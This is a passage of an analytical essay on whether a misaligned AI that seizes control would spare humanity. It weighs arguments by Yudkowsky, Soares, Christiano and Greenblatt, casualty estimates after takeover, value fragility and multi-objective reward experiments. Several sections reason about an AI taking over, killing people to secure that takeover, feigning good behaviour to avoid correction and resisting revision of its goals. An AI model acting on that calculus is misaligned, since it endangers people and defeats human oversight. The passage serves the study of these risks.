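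Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so it would have been right to predict that such a rich man would spare a little for others. One added that humanity would be asking to keep what it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky's point was narrower: Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and whether he wants to matters far more than how rich he is. If he gave $77 each to random projects, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion projects, and many more than that are possible.

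The argument shows that a weight of zero secures nothing for people, however rich the AI becomes, but it does little to show that a small positive weight would fail. The figure 4.5 × 10^-10 is also a share of only one star's output. For an AI that expects to control 10^22 stars, leaving the gap would mainly cause a slight delay.

People also can't rely on buying the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 hours to 45. But the law assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that people's labour is worth more than the land they live on, and it didn't protect horses when cars replaced them.

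### An AI in a hurry

A month's delay is a small loss only for a patient AI, one that values a galaxy settled in a billion years as highly as one settled tomorrow. If the AI instead discounts the future at a constant rate of r per year, postponing all its plans by T years loses a fraction 1 − exp(−rT) of their value. The table shows this loss for several rates. The first row includes only the loss from galaxies that become unreachable.

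| Discount rate per year | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 trillionths | 190 trillionths |
| 0.001% | 0.8 millionths | 10 millionths |
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 50% | 4% | 39% |

When an AI's other aims are linear, the minimum weight it must give to keeping people alive is roughly equal to the fraction of value it would lose by doing so. An AI that discounts the future by 0.001% a year is far more patient than any human investor, but to wait a month for people, it would need to give them about 50,000 times as much weight as a perfectly patient AI would. An AI that gives people a weight of one billionth would wait a month only if its discount rate were below about one hundred-millionth a year.

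Greenblatt recognises impatience as an exception to his estimates, but points out that it also makes a takeover less attractive, because an impatient AI loses much of the value before the takeover is complete and so has more reason to accept a deal with people. This argument works for high discount rates. At 5 per cent a year, an AI loses 39 per cent of the value during a ten-year takeover. At 0.001 per cent a year, it loses only 0.01 per cent, which would hardly discourage it. Over a wide range of low discount rates, an AI would therefore still want to take over, and a minute weight on human preferences would save nobody.

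Competition has a similar effect. If all AIs waited a month, together they would lose very little, but a single AI that moved a few days late might lose much of its share to a rival. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

### Christiano's case for a little kindness

In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that an AI might well give at least a minute weight to what people want. He used "kindness" to mean caring, at least slightly, that whatever weak creatures exist get what they want. Soares called this **pseudokindness** because he thought the ordinary word carried too much baggage. Christiano measured it by the share of resources an agent would devote to it. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 per cent confident that an AI's share would be below a trillionth, and he wanted to know what could justify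 that confidence.

His main evidence is that people are kind in this sense. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weak creatures. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so a millionth is about $100 million a year. People kill cows to get something they want, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily trivial gain.

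Soares doubts that people have pseudokindness. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could spend it on helping the fish to grow up and learn the meaning of friendship. If people met a young alien species, he expects they would teach it friendship instead of granting its wishes. On this account, human care for other creatures comes with a desire to improve them, so humans, Christiano's one example of pseudokindness, don't have it.

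Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help some creatures would ask them what they want, and would change the plan if the creatures hated it. It is possible to tell that a creature doesn't want to be killed without working out its deepest wishes. Soares was more worried about creatures with inconsistent wishes, who might approve of every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. This might happen to teenagers who could permanently commit themselves to their current philosophy.

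But the fish survive in both versions of Soares's example. His doubt is a good reason not to expect an AI's care to make people's lives good by their own standards, though a much weaker reason to expect the AI to let them die.

Farm animals are a more troubling case. Another reader pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, so even a weight on kindness well above a millionth doesn't save them. Christiano had set this problem aside by considering only AIs without strong preferences opposed to human survival. That is fair when the question is whether an AI would have any kindness, but people would need that kindness to outweigh the AI's other preferences.

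In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka questioned whether an AI's kindness would stay directed at creatures that already exist. He expects that, on reflection, he would care just as much about minds that could exist, some of which might be more appealing. An AI that thought the same way might replace people with an idealised version of humanity. Christiano replied that Habryka seemed to be claiming that people themselves, after long thought, would want to destroy existing creatures and replace them with better ones.

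#### How likely is a kind preference?

Christiano also argues that varied preferences make a little kindness more likely. Preferences vary widely, both between people and within each person, and an AI's may be just as messy. A mind with more separate preferences has more chances for one of them to be kind. Suppose an AI has a million preferences of equal weight, each with an independent probability p of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is 63 per cent if p is one in a million, but only 0.1 per cent if p is one in a billion. Nobody has measured p or knows whether the preferences would be independent.

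Yudkowsky and Soares challenge both assumptions in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that only humans tend to pick up preferences from almost any concept they meet, a quirk perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal life. They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another, so that its other preferences would distort a small preference for free people getting what they want.

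Yudkowsky has also listed about ten accidents of human history that encouraged kindness. People needed to trade favours, for example, and they used empathy to predict one another. By Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky concludes that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being kind and AIs close to none. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten separate causes each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some such causes too, and kindness will vary less between minds than if it depended on a single accident. AIs have causes of their own, since they learn to imitate kind people and their training rewards them for appearing kind.

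Yudkowsky expects such training to produce substitutes for kindness, much as evolution gave people drives that they now satisfy with ice cream and condoms. Christiano replies that people's kindness came from similar or even weaker pressures and survived in new circumstances. This is a good answer to anyone who puts the chance of kindness at zero. But because we have only one example of a kind species, it gives little help in judging whether the chance is 5 per cent or 50.

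#### Would anything remove it?

A mind that uses a trillionth of its resources for kindness is only a trillionth worse off, so there is almost no selection pressure against the preference. Yudkowsky replies that evolution shaped people while they were fairly dim and had little time to act on them once they were clever, whereas developers keep optimising AIs as they become more capable. Christiano found this the most compelling of Yudkowsky's arguments, but he thinks it works only if kindness is a real disadvantage during training. He agrees that enough such training would eventually remove kindness.

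Selection could also continue after training. If AIs built new AIs for many generations, the ones best at seizing resources might come to dominate. One commenter noted that a patient AI could escape this pressure by behaving as ruthlessly as its rivals and acting on its own values only once the competition was over. But it couldn't put off sparing people until then, unless it stored copies of their brains and revived them later.

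The exchange narrowed the disagreement a little. Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in precisely the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He also became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive but warp them, instead of killing them. Two years later, he and Yudkowsky nevertheless called it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, on another page of their supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* They don't claim certainty. They compare their warning to shouting that a friend will die as she lifts a vial of poison to her lips, even though a brilliant doctor might save her.

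### From slight caring to a slight share

An AI might prefer that humans survive and still do nothing to preserve them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about people is not the same as being willing to give up a slight share of resources for them. Suppose that preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy. That galaxy may be only a billionth of what the AI can reach, but it contains a hundred billion stars. An AI that liked people a little and galaxies a lot would take the galaxy, unless each additional galaxy mattered less to it or it valued variety.

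Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring, he meant that the AI would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when it had to choose. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader agreed that this describes some human behaviour, and that of a mind made up of many competing parts. But he thought it a poor description of an AI whose behaviour is shaped by rewards through reinforcement learning.

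A minute weight on keeping people alive can mean two different preferences. One AI would give up a billionth of whatever it has to keep people alive. Another values their survival as much as a million stars. Suppose each can reach 10^22 stars and would lose 160 billion of them by delaying a month to keep people alive. The first AI would wait and the second wouldn't. If they could reach only 10^16 stars and lost the same fraction, a month's delay would lose them 160,000 stars, and both would wait. People are therefore less safe with the second kind of AI the more stars it can reach.

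People can easily misjudge which kind of caring they have in mind. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains a thousand for every star it uses. This AI would wait only about two minutes to save eight billion people, because their lives are worth eight million stars to it and each month of delay loses 160 billion stars. The reader had expected it to slow its expansion to save them, because their lives outweigh the solar system but are worth far less than everything within reach.

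A stronger aim may also require the same matter. An AI that acts on faint preferences may act on one to turn Earth into something else, such as a perfect ecosystem or a planet-sized source of work for personal assistants. Greenblatt replied that the AI could do that and still keep people alive using few resources, since they could live elsewhere.

This doesn't help if the competing aim concerns people themselves. Soares observed that an AI could easily devote no resources to something it values if it values a close substitute more. Suppose an AI devotes a millionth of its resources to human-like minds, with no diminishing returns, and an artificial imitation gives it twice as much value per unit of resources as a living person. The whole millionth then goes to imitations. For people to survive, the AI has to care about the particular people who exist, not only about their qualities.

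The AI also has to carry out its choice to spare Earth. The reader who raised the objection suggested that an AI with a slight inclination to do so might follow it if it faced a single decision, but that replacing a galaxy takes many decisions, and the AI could change its mind at each one. If it had a 99% chance of keeping to its choice at each decision, it would have about a 1-in-23,000 chance of keeping to it through a thousand. A coherent planner wouldn't waver like this, but Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never pursue tiny priorities well when these take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, and that an AI might be the same.

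### How many people would die?

Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate the odds of survival if misaligned AIs have seized practically all power. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. In a reply to a reader, he attributed this more to trade than to kindness. For example, aliens that the AIs met later might reward them for having spared humanity. He thinks a small motive would have about a 20 per cent chance of failing because of impatience, competition or neglect, so the chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough to save people is about 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources.

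The table shows how he divides the risk of extinction, which he defines as the takeover leading to every human's death within 300 years.

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A desire to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total, as he rounds it | 25% |

In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. He therefore estimates that, overall, about half of the people alive at the time would die.

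A minute weight would hardly protect people during the takeover itself. Suppose that killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success by one percentage point. By sparing them, it would give up about 1 per cent of everything it hopes to gain, roughly 600 million times what it would lose from a month's delay. Christiano expects a very powerful AI not to face this choice, because it could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. The danger is greater with an AI that is only just strong enough to win.

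These probabilities are guesses and can change a lot. One commenter on Soares's essay gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

In 2026, John Clark Levin responded that the outcome is likely to be much closer to all or nothing. He doubts that an AI would care enough about people to take power without killing them, yet so little that it killed billions as a side effect of building factories. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would also fight back, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Their defences might hold for a while and then fail all at once, as hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents. About half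 of them kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

He also doubts that a rogue AI would carefully weigh human lives against galaxies. When current AI systems slip into a deluded or malicious persona, they often defy people, and a superintelligence with a similar fault might kill everyone even if this severely harmed its own interests.

Levin gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. These numbers are consistent if the chance of a takeover is 37 per cent and nearly every takeover kills at least 1 per cent of humanity.

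Greenblatt's 50 per cent is an average that would be the same if half of all takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed no one, so the airliner comparison doesn't refute it. Levin's argument about resistance is stronger, because Greenblatt expects many people to die in futures where humanity survives. But the argument assumes people would see the danger coming and could resist enough to make extermination worthwhile for the AI. They might be unable to do either against an AI as powerful as the one in Christiano's estimate.

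Greenblatt and Levin agree that the gap between their estimates shouldn't change what most people do about AI. How much the gap affects V depends on how value scales with resources. Suppose, generously, that any survivors outside a zoo went on to build a common-sense utopia around one star. If the value humanity can add has a low ceiling, the expected fraction of achievable value after a takeover would be about 0.6 on Greenblatt's figures and 0.17 on Levin's. If value is proportional to resources, it would be less than one part in 10^22 on both.

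## What if the AI's version of human preferences leaves something out?

So far we have mostly assumed that the human term H accurately captures what people value and that the AI's main fault is giving it too little weight. But an AI could also give a large weight to a human term that omits something people care about. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing these two faults. A value with a low weight can still shape the future once the AI's other aims are nearly saturated, but the AI has no reason to spend even plentiful resources on a missing value, because that value adds nothing to its objective.

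### The same best day

The future that repeats the same best day forever comes from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. The mind that creates it has almost all human values but lacks boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. In a variant, the mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In another, an AI makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

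A superintelligence wouldn't see the repeated day as a mistake, because the day is perfect by its own objective, which has no term for novelty. One objection is that any capable mind needs some taste for novelty, or it would never find anything better. Yudkowsky responds in *In Praise of Boredom* that people value a steady trickle of novelty for itself, and that such a trickle isn't the most efficient way to explore.

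A small calculation supports him. Suppose an AI has time for a trillion experiences, and the quality of each new kind is a random number between 0 and 1. Trying a new kind means giving up one repetition of the best so far, so it is worth doing only while the expected improvement, multiplied by the remaining time, exceeds that loss. The AI should stop when its best experience is within about a millionth of perfection, which takes about a million attempts on average. It then repeats that experience for the remaining 99.9999 per cent of the time.

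Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to build an AI that lacks only novelty, since engineers with that much skill could almost certainly include novelty too. They use the example to argue that an AI's version of human preferences can be nearly complete and still produce a future of little worth. Whether such a future has little worth depends on whose standard we use. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with it, so by their standard the omission loses no value.

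### Care that misses people

An AI might also have the right words in its objective but attach the wrong meaning to them. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI could pursue "free people getting what they want" and produce something people would hate. It might grant every wish that stays within a fixed energy limit, including somebody's wish to end humanity. It might separate people so that they can't kill one another, but let most of them ruin their own minds with careless wishes. It might satisfy spite and vengeance as readily as love, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted all animals as people, with almost equal weight, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a simulation and leave the copies alone, so that the first person to master the controls becomes dictator until the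 stars die out.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. A larger weight on human preferences would not help in any of them. For example, an AI that mistook nematodes for people would make more nematodes if the weight were larger.

But the cases differ greatly in how much people lose. The nematode paradise has no people. Under the permanent values of the 2020s, people might be healthy, rich and frustrated, and someone who thinks there is a low limit on the value humanity can add could rate that future fairly well. Yudkowsky and Soares show that there are many ways to miss, but not how many of them would lose nearly everything.

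### Why the missing part goes to its minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* contains a proof about what happens to the things people care about that an AI's objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes a person cares about and doesn't depend on the others. More of any attribute is better for the person, but a cost function C also rises with every attribute, and a state of the world is feasible only if C is at or below zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can be.

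Whenever the robot settles on a state, every attribute the proxy ignores must be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the shared limit to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then go up, so the robot would not have settled yet.

This requires three conditions. First, each attribute has to draw on the same limited resources. If novelty used no resources, or came automatically with something in the proxy, the robot would gain nothing by removing it. Second, the proxy has to keep rising without end, because a robot that had enough of every attribute in the proxy would have no use for the freed resources. Third, the robot has to optimise fully. With a mixed objective, wH + (1 − w)A, having enough of the listed human values doesn't by itself protect the unlisted ones, because the AI can always spend the resources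 on A if more resources always increase A.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the result is bad. Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy can push the person's utility below any chosen level. The lowest possible value of an ignored attribute must be low enough, and the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a *compact* set, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure compactness if benefits and costs both add up attribute by attribute and the cost of a further unit never approaches zero.

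The floor does much of the work, as an example with two attributes shows. Let the person's utility be

U = (1 − exp(−p)) + (1 − exp(−q))

with p + q ≤ 0, and let the robot's proxy contain only p. The best feasible utility is 0, at p = q = 0. If q can't fall below 0, the robot does no harm. With a floor of −1, it reduces utility to about −1.1, and with a floor of −5 to about −146. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's discussion of the second theorem in *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, names only compactness as the key criterion. The later text adds the low floor.

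The natural lower limit for a good such as novelty or friendship is to have none of it. The theorem's losses are unlimited only if something can become much worse than absent, as when comfort gives way to agony.

The losses are milder in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example. A company ranks online content and cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best ranking gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 for each and nothing for the other two, a total of 14.1. The users and the company keep 71 per cent of the best total. They don't lose more because negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up the limit instead of freeing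 it. In their simulation, utility first rises, then levels off and drops below its starting point, since the initial ranking already had plenty of diversity and wellbeing.

### Three goods and one budget

The AI reduces an ignored good to its minimum, but how much value is lost depends on how V combines the goods. Suppose people value company, freedom and novelty, which receive shares x, y and z of a single budget. The AI's human term includes only company and freedom. If the AI puts full weight on this term and the term treats the two goods as equally important, the AI sets x and y to a half and z to zero.

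If V is the product of the three, scaled to reach 1 at an even split, then V = 27xyz. With none of the third good, V is zero, however much company and freedom people have. Suppose instead that V is the average of three satiable parts, each of which comes close to its maximum with a billionth of the budget. People then have all they could want of two goods and none of the third, and they keep two thirds of the achievable value.

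Most people's values probably lie somewhere between a product and a sum. A standard formula from economics covers the range:

V is proportional to (x^r + y^r + z^r)^(1/r)

At r = 1, the goods are perfect substitutes, so more company fully makes up for lost novelty. As r falls towards 0, the formula approaches a product, in which nothing makes up for that loss.

| r | Value left when the AI ignores one good of three |
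|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 0% |

Even when the goods are substitutes, omitting one can greatly reduce the value achieved if it produces much more value than the others from the same resources. With V = 0.1x + 0.1y + z, an AI that ignores z loses 90 per cent of the achievable value. If value is linear and Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a few uses of resources are far better than the rest, people stand to lose most when H omits the best use.

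The next table compares an incomplete human term with a complete one that has a tiny weight. In it, the AI's other aims are linear, and each satiable good needs about a billionth of the universe.

| How V combines the three goods | All three goods, weight of one in a million | Two of the three goods, full weight |
|---|---|---|
| Product of satiable goods | 99.7% | 0% |
| Average of satiable goods | 99.7% | 67% |
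| Sum of equal linear goods | 0% | 100% |

Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction matters most in the top row. The AI with the tiny weight spends about 21 billionths of the universe on people and gives them nearly everything they could want, while the AI with the full weight spends all of it on people and achieves nothing. The order reverses in the bottom row, where the AI with the tiny weight keeps everything for its other aims, and leaving out novelty does no harm because company and freedom are just as good. An incomplete human term is therefore worse than a small weight if human goods are satiable and depend on one another, but not always.

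### Stopping, holding still and asking again

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that several changes to the AI avoid the loss. To illustrate them with the three goods, suppose the world starts with a fifth of the budget on company, a fifth on freedom and three fifths on novelty. V is again the product, and starts at 0.65. An AI that ignores novelty moves resources from it to the other two, and V rises to 1 when all three have a third each. V then falls to 0.55 when novelty is down to a tenth, and to zero when novelty has nothing left.

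Stopping the AI at the right moment would therefore capture everything, but it is hard to know when to stop because the proxy keeps rising throughout. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works that discuss limiting an AI's power to optimise when its objective may be wrong.

Another remedy is to make the robot leave every unlisted attribute as it is. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for people. In the example, though, three fifths of the budget must stay in novelty and the other two goods already have equal shares, so the robot can't improve anything and V stays at 0.65. It is also hard to tell a robot to preserve things that nobody has listed.

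People could instead revise the proxy as the world changes. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a sufficiently destructive robot could do great damage between revisions, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an unlisted attribute only to raise a listed one. At each revision, people list the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of the shared limit. Every small step then makes them better off, until they can no longer tell which attributes matter most.

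Combining the two remedies gives the best result. At each revision, people list only the attribute they most want more of and the one they can best spare, and the robot holds everything else constant. In the example, the robot first trades novelty for company until each has two fifths, which raises V to 0.86. Trading company for freedom then raises V to 0.97, and another trade between novelty and company raises it to 0.99. If this continues, V approaches 1, although the robot's objective never includes more than two of the three goods at a time.

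So an AI doesn't need a complete list of human values if people can keep correcting it. But people have to notice which of their values has become scarce, which is difficult if they never thought of it as a value. The AI also mustn't change the world faster than they can react, or interfere with their corrections. If an AI has already taken control of the future with an incomplete H, people can no longer use any of these remedies.

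### Many factors, all of which have to go well

Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the whole future as the product of several factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average value is only 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

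If we treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future, the average future achieves about 6.5 per cent of the achievable value, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly great. More than half of futures achieve less than 2 per cent.

To make this plausible, they describe futures with one large flaw. A free and happy society might ban its most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. Or it might consist almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible. If diversity matters a lot, that future could lose nearly all its value even though nobody in it is unhappy.

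Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison with individual lives gives weaker support. They point out that a life that goes well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain may be closer in value to the median life than to the best one. Such a flaw removes much of the life's value but still leaves a good deal, because a median life is worth living.

Their survey of moral views suggests the same. Socialists, environmentalists, religious conservatives and defenders of animals can each regard the present world as a moral catastrophe, for different reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim that any of these views would rate a world that stayed this way as worse than extinction. For most people, a serious flaw seems to reduce a world's value to a small fraction of what it could have been, but very few flaws reduce it to zero.

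The result also depends heavily on the five factors being independent. If a common cause made all five always take the same value, the average future would score a sixth instead of a thirty-second, and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. An AI's understanding of people might well be such a cause, since an AI that understands why people want autonomy probably also understands why they want variety.

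The share of achievable value an AI secures depends on how many factors there are and how accurately it captures each. At 90 per cent accuracy on every factor, it would secure 59 per cent of the achievable value with five factors and 12 per cent with twenty. To secure half, it would need 87 per cent accuracy on each of five factors, but more than 99 per cent on each of a hundred. Nobody knows how many factors there are, and the number depends partly on how finely one divides human values.

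### Would a learned model forget a whole value?

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, questioned the fragility argument in 2019. She noted that its examples come from people writing down values and forgetting one, such as consciousness. Someone describing a face in words might likewise forget to mention nostrils. Modern systems learn what faces look like from examples, and their picture of a face is imperfect but usually has nostrils. She guessed that a learned model of human values would be wrong in similarly minor ways.

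Her case is stronger if the goods are satiable. A forgotten good has zero weight, but a learned model that underrates novelty still gives it some. Suppose human preferences are the average of three satiable goods (company, freedom and novelty), and the AI's human term gives novelty only a millionth of the weight of each of the others. If the AI has no other aims, novelty still gets nearly a third of the universe, because additional company and freedom soon add very little value.

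This protection disappears when the AI also has linear aims and gives human preferences as a whole a weight of one in a million. The AI then devotes nothing to novelty unless novelty's weight within those preferences is at least a five-hundredth of the weight on each of the other goods. If it is a fiftieth, people get 90 per cent of the novelty they could want. A roughly correct version of human preferences may therefore be good enough when the AI gives it full weight, but may leave people without an entire good when the AI gives it a low weight.

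The main reply to Grace is that nobody has defined what counts as a small error. Two futures that look similar to a machine may look completely different to people, and a powerful AI searches for the future its model rates highest. When researchers let a computer search freely for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they often get noise and repetitive patterns instead of a recognisable object. A network that is very good at recognising ordinary photographs of cats can still respond most strongly to an image no person would call a cat. Experiments have measured comparable failures in learned models of human preferences when those models are optimised hard.

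This reply applies to an AI that maximises a fixed model over every possible future. The same errors may do little harm if the search stays close to familiar futures, or if the model keeps learning from people as the world changes. Errors also matter more in some directions than in others. Near the best future, a small mistake of size d loses roughly half of λd², where λ measures how sharply V bends in that direction. A mistake of 0.1 loses 1 per cent of the achievable value if λ is 2, and half of it if λ is 100. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which mistakes an AI is likely to make and how far it can act on them. People who share a view of human values can still disagree about both.

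Grace's other objection was that if AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether the corrections come faster than the AIs' influence grows. She also thought that a somewhat misaligned AI might leave people with a future they would call a wonderful utopia, though not the best one possible.

Neither point helps if an AI only pretends to share people's aims. If it behaves well to avoid correction, its behaviour gives its developers no reason to correct its real aims, which may be far from human ones. Grace's comparison with faces is persuasive about what a system can learn to recognise, but a system can model human values very well without sharing them.

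### Pointing at people's wishes

An AI that aimed to do what people want might not need a model of every human value, because it could learn the rest from them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in principle. They write in a note that giving an AI all human values can't be harder than giving it a goal that points at humanity and at what people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. With such a goal, nobody would have to list every desire and permanently fix its weight.

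Such an AI wouldn't need a separate term for novelty. People would get bored with the repeated day and want something else, which would give the AI a reason to provide it. If their values changed over the next thousand years, the AI's aim would change too.

Defining an AI's objective as what people want on reflection also reduces the number of things that have to go right. If the factors multiply and each concept in the objective secures 90 per cent of its factor, twenty separate values give 12 per cent of the achievable value, while the three concepts "people", "want" and "on reflection" give 73 per cent. This comparison is too favourable to the proposal, because an error in one of these three concepts can be much worse than 10 per cent. An AI that misunderstands "people" may build a paradise for nematodes. One that misunderstands "want" may alter people until all they wish for is the same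 day repeated. The AI therefore has to rely on wishes it hasn't tampered with, but tampering is hard to define when the AI influences everything people see and learn.

Yudkowsky and Soares think today's training methods are far too crude to instil such a goal, and they compare the present state of the proposal to alchemy. That judgement rests on their book's wider argument about how developers train AIs. Someone who expects those methods to give an AI roughly the aims its developers intended will find the proposal much more promising.

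They consider getting the pointer right less important than having the AI let people change it when they discover a mistake, even if the change completely alters what it will do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot also needs this property, since people repair its incomplete objective by revising it repeatedly. An AI with an incomplete aim of its own has a reason to resist revision, because afterward it would no longer pursue that aim. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's willingness to accept changes to become harder to preserve as it grows more capable.

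## What have experiments with weighted objectives found?

Developers already train language models on several objectives at once, each with a numerical weight. They can lower one weight and measure how much of that objective the model still achieves, or let a model optimise an imperfect version of human preferences very hard. Such experiments can test parts of the theory, but they can't show what a superintelligence would do, because none of these systems divides matter and energy between aims, and most of them only choose among short pieces of text. The results show whether performance on an objective drops gradually or suddenly as its weight falls. They don't give fractions of achievable value, because nobody can place a chatbot's scores on a scale from extinction to the best feasible future.

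### Training on several rewards

A *reward model* is a network that scores responses, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of them. With one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, developers can train a language model to maximise

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness − β × (distance from the original model)

The last term penalizes differences from the model that training started with. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every response keeps its original probability and grows as the probabilities change.

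In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of the language model LLaMA-7B with different weights w on helpfulness and the rest of the weight on harmlessness. When asked for the Secretary of State's home address, the model trained only for helpfulness gave what it claimed was a private address. At w = 0.4 it gave a public office address, and at w = 0.1 it refused. Putting most of the weight on harmlessness didn't always make the answers harmless, though. When asked how to sell drugs, the model at w = 0.4 said that it couldn't teach this, but then offered advice on finding out which drugs were in demand.

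The office address is a compromise, which a sum of two linear terms should never produce when the terms compete for the same resources. One reason for it is that some responses do fairly well on both rewards. The other is the penalty. Suppose a model has only two possible responses, one that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness and one that does the reverse, and that it originally gives each half the time. The best probability for the helpful response is then

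1/(1 + exp((1 − 2w)/β))

| Weight on helpfulness | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 14% | 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 31% | 1.8% | practically 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 49% | 45% | 12% |

As the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks, the gradual trade-off turns back into the all-or-nothing choice of the linear model. The trade-off in these experiments may therefore be gradual largely because of the third aim of resembling the original model. An AI that had taken control of the future needn't have that aim.

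He, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something close to the all-or-nothing result in a simpler task. In *One Model for All*, they trained an agent to control a fisherman who can either fish or gather wood. They used nine pairs of weights, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, and one of the two rewards dominated the solutions. When they added a penalty for departing from the requested balance of rewards, a single agent could follow many different requests. So a plain weighted sum doesn't produce a proportional split, but developers can get one by explicitly training for it.

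#### How much of each reward survives

*MAP* (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a small language model, OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, the system generated 16 responses and picked one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. The researchers chose the weights to raise humour, helpfulness and harmlessness to a given percentile of the original model's scores. The table shows the average scores. Higher is better, and zero has no special meaning.

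| Rewards the system aimed to raise | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 |
| Humour only | 2.52 | −1.42 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.99 | −0.75 | −0.35 |
| Harmlessness only | 1.97 | −1.86 | 0.97 |
| All three, to the 60th percentile | 2.48 | −1.33 | 0.48 |
| All three, to the 70th percentile | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 |

A reward given no weight often ended up lower than before. Selecting for helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness from 0.25 to −0.35, and selecting for harmlessness alone made the model less helpful. Giving weight to helpfulness, harmlessness and humour raised all three. In the last row, the gain in humour is 93 per cent of the gain from selecting for humour alone. The corresponding figures are 57 per cent for harmlessness and 25 per cent for helpfulness.

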